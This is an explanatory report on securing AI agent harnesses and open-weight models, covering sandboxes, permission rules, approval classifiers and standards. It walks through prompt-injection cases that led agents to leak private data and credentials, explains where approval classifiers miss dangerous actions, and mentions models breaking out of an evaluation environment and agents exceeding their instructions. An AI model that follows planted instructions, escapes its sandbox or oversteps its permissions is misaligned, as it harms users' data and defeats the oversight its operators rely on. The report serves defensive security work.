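# Security standards for AI agent harnesses and open-weight models: how agents are hardened and who sets the norms

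## Agent harnesses, open weights and security standards: the background

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, for example to search the web, edit files or send messages. The model itself only produces text. The agent harness is the software that carries out the model's tool calls and holds its permissions, credentials, memory and logs. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI are harnesses for programming. Because an agent acts on real systems, a mistake or a hostile instruction can destroy data or leak secrets. Governments, companies and volunteer groups have started to write norms to prevent this. The norms have to cover agents built on both closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

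The word "harness" has no settled definition. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces it from horse tack to the "test harness" in which programmers run code under controlled conditions, and then to the layer that controls an agent while it works. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) credits the term "agent harness" to a February 2026 blog post by Mitchell Hashimoto, but Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, had already called the core of Codex a harness on 23 January. The usual formula, agent = model + harness, came from the company LangChain in March.

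### The agent loop

Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes the loop in Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, details of the working folder and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs (for example, a request to list the files in a folder). After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and their outputs become part of the model's context, the text it works from at the next step.

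When a model writes a tool call to delete a folder, nothing is deleted until the harness passes the call to the operating system. The harness also has the login tokens, the network connection and the user's file permissions. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, writes that the model's reply "is a request, not a decision". Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* makes the same distinction and adds that the harness becomes the security boundary when no person checks each step.

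Most harnesses built with security in mind have a permission layer, which sorts calls into those that run automatically, those that need a person's approval and those that never run. Many also have a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) shows that either protection can fail while the other holds. A process inside a sound sandbox can still delete the project it is working on if the permission rules allow it. Approval rules, in turn, cannot contain a process that has escaped its sandbox.

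Limits on an agent have to be enforced outside the model, because a prompt can only inform the model about them. Codex, for example, describes its sandbox in the prompt and includes instructions on when to ask the user for permission, but this text does not enforce the restrictions. Shaket (2026), in *Agent harness engineering*, makes outside enforcement the main design rule, with permissions, sandboxing and policy enforced as infrastructure. Macedo makes it part of the definition of a harness, which must have at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. This requirement is minimal, since a cap on the number of steps would seem to meet it and still leave the whole disk exposed. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a harness does not provide isolation by default.

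Hu (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, examined 70 publicly available agent projects and found that intermediate isolation was common and high-assurance auditing was rare. Joshi wrote a 30-item checklist from his experience of building one harness, then applied it to that harness. The harness met 11 items and failed 14, and he left five untested. Among the failures, it did not hide stored credentials from every tool or mark outside text as data. These results cover one program, assessed by its own builder, so they are weak evidence about commercial products.

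Some evidence also suggests that the harness changes how dangerous a given model is. Gertler and colleagues cite a test that OpenAI built after its models broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. In preliminary runs, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their assignment could fall more than 100-fold under the production harness and system prompt, compared with the research set-up. The figure comes from the developer and applies to one evaluation. The harness and prompt also changed together, so the harness may not account for the whole reduction.

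### A bug report and three abilities

Suppose an agent helps maintain a software project. It can read bug reports that anyone can post on a public page, see a private repository (a store of code and its history), and reach the internet. The owner asks it to go through the open reports, and one of them contains instructions for the agent to fetch private material and publish it. If the model complies, this is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads and the model follows them.

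Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated almost exactly this on the code-hosting site GitHub, using test repositories. The agent, running on Claude 4 Opus, read a planted report in a public repository, collected personal details from private ones, including the user's salary, and put them into a public pull request (a proposed change to the code). According to Invariant Labs, which sells defences against such attacks, the software that connected the agent to GitHub had no bug. That software worked through the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, so a stranger's text could steer actions that carried the user's full rights. Nothing checked the text on its way in or the data on its way out. The desktop application asked the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "always allow" and stop checking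 the calls.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, explains why a language model may follow instructions planted in the text it reads. A database engine handles data and commands differently, so it can treat a customer's input only as data. A language model has no such built-in distinction, because it only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far. Training and special markings can make an attack less likely to work, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate the problem as programmers did with databases. He therefore wants designers to rely more on safeguards that limit what the system can do, and less on catching malicious text before it arrives.

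Most of the vocabulary of agent security describes such safeguards, and the bug report is a convenient place to see what each would do.

A trust boundary is the line at which data or requests from a less trusted source must be checked. The most obvious one here is between the public page and the agent's context. Joshi counts six kinds of input that cross into a harness: the model's output, tool and web content, project files, extensions, text from other agents, and anything that starts work when nobody is present. The model's output needs checking because, once the model has read the planted report, its next tool call may follow the stranger's instructions.

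Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task needs. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes the 1975 wording of the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, that programs should use "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Coding agents routinely inherit access to the user's files, credentials and network on installation, whatever the task. An agent sorting public bug reports, for example, needs only a credential limited to the public repository.

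A sandbox would keep the agent's commands away from other files on the owner's computer. It would not necessarily have stopped the GitHub theft, because the data travelled through an approved connection. In Codex, for instance, the sandbox covers only the built-in command tool, and external tools the user connects must enforce their own limits.

Egress control is a rule, enforced outside the model, on where an agent may send data. A list of permitted internet addresses would probably have included GitHub, where the secrets appeared, because the agent had work to do there. An effective rule would have had to restrict what the agent could post publicly.

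An attacker can easily trick an AI agent into stealing data if the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", gave this combination its popular name in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), published on 16 June. He advises users never to combine the three, and he distrusts products that claim to filter out, say, 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security.

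If the agent can't access the private repository, the planted instruction may still work, but the agent has nothing secret to leak. The attacker can still waste the owner's money by making the agent do other work, according to Software Mansion's *Security*. Access to private code is usually the hardest ability to remove from a coding agent, since private code is what people want help with.

If the agent is kept from reading untrusted content, for instance by limiting it to reports from team members, the stranger's instruction never reaches the model. But the owner then loses help with public reports, which was the reason for using the agent. The restriction also has to cover search results, downloaded files and tool descriptions, since any of them can contain planted text.

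Without an outward channel, the model may still read the attacker's instruction and the private code, but it cannot send the code to the attacker. Closing every channel is difficult, because a link in a reply or a request to load an image can carry data out. Some attacks also do damage without sending data out. OpenAI's guide gives a hypothetical example in which text in a repository tells a coding agent to install an unapproved software component and switch off a security test. The defence in that case is to let the agent propose changes but not merge them, and to have the repository block unsafe changes.

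Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule and widens it to cover this second kind of harm. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. A task that needs all three requires supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta concedes that a person may approve a warning without reading it, which is much the same weakness as the "always allow" setting. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

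### Open models and open harnesses

"Open" can describe the model or the harness, but the two uses are largely unrelated. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) defines open-weight models as ones that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run on their own infrastructure. The weights are the numbers that training produces. A developer can publish them but keep the training data and training code secret, so "open-weight" is a narrower claim than "open-source". A harness is ordinary software, and it is open-source when its developer publishes the code under a licence that lets others use and change it.

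A harness and the model it runs need not be equally open. OpenAI publishes the code for its Codex CLI harness but keeps its leading models closed. Users can change the address to which Codex sends its prompts, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that the harness can work with any model behind a compatible interface, including an open-weight model on the user's own machine. A company can also build an open-weight model into a product with a closed harness.

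Open harnesses and open weights affect security in different ways. Outsiders can read an open harness to see how it decides which commands to run, and they can remove the checks from their own copy. The Linux Foundation, which campaigns for open models, acknowledges that no single developer controls weights once they are released and that modified versions can be hard to trace. Those versions can lose model-level safeguards, meaning the refusals and other protections trained into the original model. The provider of a closed model runs the model service and can watch for abuse there, but an organisation that runs downloaded weights inside its own harness has to supply every layer of protection itself.

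### The forms of a security norm

People use the term "security standard" for documents with very different levels of authority. The table distinguishes seven types by who writes them, how binding they are and how compliance is checked.

| Form | Who writes it | Whether it binds | How someone could check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal standard | A recognised standards organisation, through a defined procedure; for example TS 104 223, on AI security, from the European body ETSI | Not by itself; a law or contract can require it | Assess the product against each requirement |
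| Government guidance | Public agencies, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | No | Self-assessment, or an outside assessor using a method the agency has published |
| Community checklist | Volunteers and industry experts; for example the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from the software-security community OWASP | No | Test the product for each listed risk |
| Protocol specification | The maintainers of a shared technical interface, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools | In practice, for the message format, because software that departs from it cannot connect; much less for security advice | Automated tests for the format, code review for the security rules |
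| Reference code | Developers who publish a working example, such as Nvidia's agent framework NOOA | No, though others may copy its defaults | Inspect the code and settings, and run tests |
| Self-regulatory rule | The companies that will follow it; Meta's Rule of Two is a one-company example | Only those who accept it, and only as far as they enforce it | Internal review, or outside auditors if the companies admit them |
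| Law | Legislatures, and regulators with delegated powers | Yes, within its scope and from its date of application | Regulators and courts can demand evidence and impose penalties |

A document's title is a poor guide to which row it belongs in. OpenAI's guide cites a draft on agent authentication submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet standards, but labels it a work in progress and "not an IETF standard". Much of what NIST publishes on agents is advice, although the agency has "standards" in its name. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies issued ten practices for handling agent incidents, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes as voluntary. Eleven days later, NIST published ten tenets for agent identity, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*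 summarises. One tenet separates what an agent may do from what it decides to try, which is the division between harness and model in the agent loop. NIST accepts that current technology does not fully meet every tenet.

A voluntary norm can gain force without legislation. Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026) describes how buyers and sellers of business software routinely negotiate security standards and audit rights. If a contract names a checklist, the supplier that signs it has to meet the checklist's requirements. Default settings in widely used software can have a similar effect. If a popular harness ships with network access switched off, that becomes a de facto norm for everyone who never changes the setting.

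Checking whether a product meets a security standard is harder than writing the standard. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* describes one such check. The British company FIOR sells a gateway that blocks unauthorised actions by agents, and it had the testing firm NCC Group evaluate 72 security claims using an NCSC method. FIOR says the assessors found no unmet claims and one area of doubt. Most buyers get less evidence than this, but the result applies to only one version of one product. A harness can change with every release, and some agents edit their own tools and settings while they run.

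Gertler and colleagues find provisions relevant to harnesses in the European Union's AI Act and in laws in Colorado and South Korea, including duties to document a system, but none of these laws prescribes a common record of the harness. An investigator may therefore know which model was running when an agent leaked a secret but be unable to establish what permissions the agent had or which sandbox it ran in.

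## Coding agents: how Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are confined

Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI run on a programmer's computer with the programmer's permissions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each document settings that restrict those permissions.

### Permission rules and approval fatigue

Claude Code applies its permission rules before any tool runs, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* (Bash is a shell, a program that runs typed commands). OpenAI says Codex has rules that match the first words of a command and then allow it, forbid it or prompt the user.

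The harness can check only the text of a command. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that once a command starts another program, the harness can neither monitor nor control what that program does. An attacker can therefore reach a forbidden tool through a permitted one. For example, a rule that allows every Python command lets an attacker run a script that can do almost anything the user can. Such rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It adds that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is much the same in practice.

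When no rule determines whether an action is allowed, a person has to decide. At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed the user's approval to write files, run shell commands or use the network. Within weeks, Anthropic saw approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop reading them and click "approve".

The usually quoted figure that users approve 93% of prompts comes from Anthropic. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the number without a method. *How we contain Claude across products* gives it as "roughly 93%" and attributes it to the company's telemetry, the usage data that the software sends back. Neither gives a sample size or a time period. By August 2026, Anthropic was giving the rate as 97%.

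A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands an agent proposes are harmless. Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. While each tester worked on a coding task, the research company running the study replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

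The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer with a live database. Anthropic also had a new product to justify. But the decline within a session is consistent with fatigue. Anthropic's usage data also shows that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people can still supervise an agent when the harness gives them fewer, larger decisions.

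Anthropic responded by adding an operating-system sandbox and an auto mode. Commands can run in the sandbox without a prompt, which Anthropic says reduced prompts by 84%. In auto mode, software approves or blocks actions for the user. Auto mode appeared as a research preview on 24 March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August.

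### Automated approval

In auto mode, a classifier model replaces the user in allowing or blocking proposed actions. It checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder, but not read-only tools or edits inside the folder. Auto mode also suspends the broad rules described above, because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If this flags the action, a slower second pass reasons through the case before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and all tool output. The agent therefore can't use explanations to persuade the classifier to approve an action, and text planted in a web page never reaches the classifier. A separate scan checks tool output for planted instructions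 before the agent reads it.

Anthropic tested the process on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The quick pass wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the slower pass reduced this to 0.4%. But adding the slower pass also raised the miss rate. On 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, the quick pass alone let through 6.6%, and the two passes together let through 17%. With only 52 cases, the true rate could be well above or below 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every prompt.

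In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the commands that had been presented to people. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each on every model tested. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's equivalent feature, Auto-review. With these protections switched off, the attack success rate averaged 0.09% for the Claude models and was 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap between the companies came from the models, which left few successful attacks for auto mode to stop, while Auto-review cut successful attacks by more than two thirds. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection in place of the companies' products, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published.

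OpenAI's reviewer has a narrower job, considering only actions that already need approval, such as a request to leave the sandbox. Everything else stays confined. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Claude Code's auto mode and its sandbox are separate settings, so if the classifier misses a dangerous command and the user hasn't switched the sandbox on, the command runs with the user's full rights.

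Classifiers also have trouble with harmful requests that seem to come from the user. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher playing the attacker emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like ordinary work but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 trials. Anthropic's model-level defences compare actions with what the user wanted, and they detected no conflict because the instruction seemed to come from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment, such as egress control and blocked access to the credential files, would have stopped the attack.

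### Operating-system sandboxes

A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. An operating-system sandbox makes the kernel refuse some of these operations. The restrictions apply to every program that a command starts, so they cover indirect access that permission rules miss.

Linux can confine a process in several ways. A namespace gives the process its own view of part of the system, for example one with a read-only home folder or no network. Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, and can block whole types of operation. Landlock lets a program permanently give up access to chosen files or folders, both for itself and for anything it then starts. On macOS, Seatbelt similarly restricts a process to the operations permitted in a written profile.

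Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Bubblewrap is a small tool that builds a sandbox out of namespaces. Codex adds a seccomp filter by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, while Claude Code has an optional one that blocks a type of connection between programs on the same machine. In Codex, Landlock is now mainly an alias for the command that tests the Linux sandbox. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* lists more options: Seatbelt, a native Windows sandbox, containers (packaged environments with their own files and processes), and gVisor, which handles a container's system calls in a separate program so that they don't go straight to the real kernel.

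With Bubblewrap, Seatbelt and ordinary containers, the agent's commands share a kernel with the rest of the computer, so a flaw in that kernel can let a hostile program escape the sandbox. NVIDIA therefore recommends a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, and considers gVisor a useful intermediate option. Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, because it did not expect the typical user to be able to judge shell commands.

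Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands. Its built-in file and web tools follow permission rules instead, and local tool servers and "hooks" (commands that run automatically at set moments) have the user's full access, as Anthropic explains. To confine all of these, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine. If a shell command fails under the sandbox's restrictions, Claude may propose running it again outside the sandbox, subject to approval. If the sandbox can't start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and continues without it. An administrator can turn both behaviours off.

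### Network proxies, secrets and logs

A file sandbox and a network limit depend on each other. As Anthropic points out, an agent with open network access can send out any secret it can read, and an agent with unrestricted file access can undo its network limits.

Claude Code routes sandboxed traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of approved domains. The list starts empty, and the user approves each new domain. The built-in proxy checks the domain name but does not decrypt the traffic, so it can't inspect what the agent sends. Codex blocks network access for commands until the user enables it. Its proxy is a separate setting, also off by default, so enabling network access without the proxy gives commands unrestricted outbound access.

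A correct list of permitted destinations can still let data be stolen, as happened in Claude Cowork. Cowork had to reach Anthropic's own service, so that address was on the list. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload the user's documents to that address, but into an attacker's account. The proxy checked the destination but not which account would receive the data. Anthropic fixed this with a new proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credential. The company now regards permitting a domain as granting access to every function available there. The GitHub theft raised the same problem.

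It is safer if the agent never holds the secret. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the sandbox contains only a limited credential. A proxy outside the sandbox checks the agent's request, such as which branch it would update, and then attaches the real GitHub token, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. Codex's cloud version supplies secrets while it prepares the environment and removes them before the agent starts. Neither arrangement protects someone who runs the tool locally with default settings. In mid-2026, Claude Code's sandbox still let commands read the files where programmers usually keep cloud and server credentials, unless the user blocked access.

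Investigators need logs after a theft. Codex can export a record of tool calls, their results and who approved them. Both the export and the inclusion of prompt text are off by default. Strong isolation can make monitoring harder. Companies that tested Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine, and Anthropic has so far responded by letting administrators retrieve event logs later. When planted text has steered an agent, the log may show only a successful, permitted call.

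### The defaults compared

The table sets out what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google documented between June and August 2026, with Anthropic's August change to approvals.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves actions | A classifier on Pro, Max and Team plans; the user on Enterprise and API accounts unless they opt in | The user, when an action needs to leave the sandbox | The user, unless the chosen approval mode skips the question |
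| Operating-system sandbox | Off until the user enables it | On | Off until the user enables it |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | The working folder | The working folder and temporary folders, except Codex's own settings and the project's version history | The project folder |
| Network access inside the sandbox | No domain allowed until the user approves it | Off | Open under the default macOS profile |

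For Gemini CLI, the table describes the sandbox around the whole program. Google also describes a sandbox for individual tool calls and explains how to disable it, but does not clearly state whether it is on by default. An independent guide, hussamahmedweb, confirms that the main sandbox option defaults to "false".

Codex has the tightest defaults of the three, but this comparison holds only for the configurations in the table. NCC Group found that protections vary between operating systems and even between the graphical and command-line versions of one product, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Users also override defaults. Before Anthropic switched to auto mode, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks.

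The three products have more protection than much of the field. Hu fixed a list of 70 agent projects on 23 March 2026 and found no isolation in 17% of them, process separation in 45%, containers in 31% and WebAssembly, a format for running code in a restricted environment, in 7%. About 40% kept no audit trail. Hu examined every project under the same 14 headings. AI agents helped to find the relevant code, and human researchers made the final judgements. In a second human check of 15 projects, 94% of the entries matched the original classifications before discussion.

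These are shares of projects, not users, so a small teaching project counts as much as a harness with millions of installations. Hu assessed Codex from published descriptions, although OpenAI publishes its code, and Claude Code from a leaked copy. The categories are also coarse, since "containers" covers both a locked-down container and one with open network access and the user's credentials inside.

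### Separately safe decisions

Elad Meged, an engineer at the security company Novee, tested all three products in continuous integration (CI), where nobody approves individual steps. In CI, a server runs jobs automatically whenever someone proposes a change to a software project, and many projects now have an agent read the proposals. Meged attacked the vendors' own public repositories in their default or recommended configurations, disclosed the findings in late July 2026 and presented the details at the Black Hat security conference in August. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports that Meged stole secrets from the repositories.

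In Anthropic's workflow, the harness approved a command because it seemed only to read information, which is usually safe. The approval relied on the output staying private, but a later step published it on the public discussion page by default, without checking what it contained. Meged told Help Net Security that prompt injection was only the means of delivery in every case, and that the vulnerabilities lay in how the harness made and combined its trust decisions.

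According to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, Anthropic issued several patches, paid Meged for his reports and registered the problem as CVE-2026-54316 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Meged says each patch closed the specific hole but also revealed where the new boundary was. In the last round, he recovered secrets without connecting to an attacker's server, writing a file or leaving a log entry.

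Google's advisory on Gemini CLI, published on 24 April (OSV, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, 2026), has the maximum severity score of 10.0. The score means that a remote attacker needed no account and no action by a user, but it doesn't measure how many systems were attacked. When Gemini CLI ran without a person present, it automatically trusted the project folder and loaded settings from it, even if the folder contained a stranger's proposed change. According to Novee, as quoted by The Hacker News (2026), those settings could start commands before the sandbox started. Gemini CLI also ignored the operator's list of permitted commands in the mode that approves everything automatically, so allowing one harmless command in effect allowed every command.

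Google tightened both checks in versions 0.39.1 and 0.40.0-preview.3. An operator now has to declare a folder trusted before Gemini CLI loads that folder's settings, whether or not a person is present. Mondoo, which reproduces the advisory, notes that automated workflows that relied on the old behaviour no longer load those settings until someone updates the workflows. Meged prefers this kind of repair because it changes the trust model rather than just blocking one attack.

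The weakness in Codex was that, in workflows whose stages share a folder, one stage could write material that the next read as trusted context. Codex protects certain folders from changes, but a fixed list covers only the places its designers thought of. Meged recommends checking trust again wherever a later step uses an earlier step's result, so that approval to read a file would not carry over to publishing it.

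Anthropic had already fixed flaws in Claude Code that let code from a newly opened folder run before the user had answered the question "Do you trust this folder?" It received three reports of such attacks between mid-2025 and January 2026, and changed Claude Code to read the folder's settings only after the user had agreed.

The vendors are less willing to revisit that agreement. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* criticises all three products for extending trust in a folder to every later change by any contributor. Mindgard, a security vendor, reported this in February 2026, and all three companies closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a bug. NVIDIA agrees with Mindgard on the principle and advises that a harness should never store an approval for reuse. But users tire of approval requests as they become more frequent. Asking again only when a change affects settings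 that can start a program would probably limit both problems.

### Four recurring failures

NVIDIA's red team, which tests the company's systems by attacking them, found more basic faults. Over six months it assessed several kinds of agents, most of them connected to workplace chat. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four failures that recurred across harnesses: no control over who could use the agent, tools that could run arbitrary code, no control over outbound network traffic, and secrets stored where the agent could read them. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it assessed or how often each failure occurred.

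Missing access control was the most common problem. Several agents held their owner's credentials but answered anyone on the company network, so colleagues could use permissions the owner had never meant to share. NVIDIA recommends limiting an agent to named users and matching its permissions to those of the person asking.

Code execution was the most damaging. Developers often let an agent run tests or install packages because those are routine tasks, but an attacker who can influence the files involved can use either to run any program. An agent without a command tool can still be dangerous if it can write to a file that another program later executes. This is similar to the Codex weakness, where one component trusts what another writes.

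Egress control made the red team's work slower and less reliable, because the testers had to do everything through the agent and couldn't connect to its machine directly. But it didn't protect credentials the agent could read, which the testers often persuaded it to reveal in the chat. NVIDIA therefore wants secrets kept in a separate manager, and agents given short-lived tokens with narrow rights when a task needs a credential.

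The defence NVIDIA's testers met most often was an instruction telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model as judge. They regularly defeated both, for instance by claiming to be administrators. Anthropic had good results for auto mode, but the two companies tested different things. Anthropic's classifier has a restricted view of the session and a long list of block rules, and Anthropic's paid testers saw plainly dangerous commands. NVIDIA's testers could adapt their attacks over a whole conversation. NVIDIA advises putting fixed limits first and model-based checks second. Anthropic takes the same position because it accepts that any check by a model will sometimes miss something.

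### Scoring a sandbox

A buyer learns very little from the word "sandboxed" in a product description. The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, published in March 2026, is an attempt to make such claims comparable. It scores each of seven sandbox layers from 0 to 4 for strength and from 0 to 3 for granularity, meaning how finely someone can adjust the control. It also records which systems the product runs on. georgebuilds, a site that presents the taxonomy, suggests using the scores to find gaps and choose additional tools to fill them.

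The taxonomy reached a wider audience through *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion article by the chief executive of Coder. Coder sells development environments, so he has a commercial interest in buyers comparing sandboxes. The article explains the strength scale, which runs from 0 to 4. At 0, nothing is enforced. At 1, the confined program could ignore the restriction. At 2, software enforces the limit, but an operator could reconfigure it. At 3, the kernel enforces it, and nobody can reverse it for the running process. At 4, the protected thing is absent from the sandbox.

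The scores below use the scale to rate Codex CLI's default settings on Linux. They cover only strength and are approximate because they are based on OpenAI's documentation, not a test.

| Layer | Codex CLI by default on Linux | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | Bubblewrap and seccomp | 3 |
| 2. Resource limits | No documented limit on processor time, memory or disk | 0 |
| 3. Filesystem boundary | The kernel restricts writing to the workspace; reading is wider | 3 for writing |
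| 4. Network boundary | Off for commands | 3 |
| 5. Credentials | Commands can read local secrets unless the user blocks the files | 0 |
| 6. Action governance | The harness requires approval to leave the sandbox, and the user can change the policy | 2 |
| 7. Observability | Event export is off | 0 |

The taxonomy also has a rule for each type of threat. It counts data theft as addressed only if the filesystem, network and credential layers all score at least 2, so Codex's defaults fail. Even when commands have no network access, connected tools and approved exceptions can still carry data out, including any secret the agent can read. Blocking access to the credential files would raise the lowest of the three scores, and the configuration would then probably pass.

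The project has scored 26 products and supplies a program that tests whether a sandbox behaves as its maker claims, but nearly all the published scores come from documentation rather than from running the program. Coder's chief executive says the taxonomy has no layer for responses after containment fails, such as cancelling credentials, and doesn't measure how quickly a person learns of a problem. He tried to score the environment that OpenAI's models escaped from in July 2026, but couldn't finish because OpenAI had published too little.

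The advice to combine products by taking the highest score at each layer is also weak, because it assumes that protections stay as strong when combined. Meged's attack on Anthropic's workflow exploited a gap between an approval check and a publishing step that both worked as designed, and scoring each layer would not have revealed the gap.

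## OpenClaw: securing an open-source assistant after its release

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and iMessage. It can run shell commands, edit files, control a browser, send email and manage a calendar. It also keeps notes between conversations and can start scheduled work while its owner is away.

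The programmer Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw in November 2025 and first called it Clawdbot, then Moltbot. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* reported that the project gained more than 85,000 GitHub stars, which work like public bookmarks, in about a week. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports about 366,000 stars in May 2026 and ranks OpenClaw sixth among all GitHub projects. Stars measure interest, so they give only a rough idea of how many people run the software.

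### One trusted operator

OpenClaw's central component is the gateway, a program that connects to the chat applications, holds the owner's credentials and assembles each prompt. By default, the model's commands run on the same computer, without a sandbox and with the owner's rights. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) point out that those rights extend to OpenClaw's own code and settings. A planted instruction could therefore make the agent switch off its protections.

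The maintainers accept this for a personal assistant. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* explains that one gateway should serve a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message the agent shares its authority over files and accounts. The maintainers call running commands without approval "intentional UX" (user experience), and they close reports of prompt injection that don't also bypass a login, a policy or a sandbox. In their view, most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

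The defaults keep most strangers from giving the agent orders. According to OpenClaw's security overview, the gateway normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Container images instead listen on an exposed address by default, so the person installing one has to make sure it requires a login. On most chat services, an unknown sender gets a pairing code, and the agent ignores that person until the owner approves. Pairing does not protect against a hostile email or web page that an approved user asks the agent to read.

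Owners can tighten these settings, but Eykholt and colleagues found them hard to understand. A rule can apply to the whole installation or to a single agent, session or tool, and some rules override others. OpenClaw's audit command looks for known mistakes, but it can miss a valid rule that permits more than the owner intended.

### Disclosed vulnerabilities

Pirch and colleagues cite a public list that had more than 100 CVE entries for OpenClaw by late April 2026, five of them critical and 41 high-severity. The count is probably higher because many researchers were examining such a famous project. One of the vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-25253, let an attacker run code on a victim's machine after a single click.

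OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* describes a flaw more specific to agents. OpenClaw gave the model a tool for changing the gateway's settings and a hand-written list of settings it was not allowed to change. The maintainers later added new settings without putting all the sensitive ones on the list, so a manipulated model could save changes that affected command execution or credential forwarding. A list of permitted settings would have been safer, because the model could not have changed a new setting until somebody added it to the list.

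That tool can no longer write settings, according to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*. The agent now requests changes through a separate tool, which accepts only defined operations and checks them against the session's permissions. In the default mode, Full Access, a permitted change still takes effect without the owner's approval.

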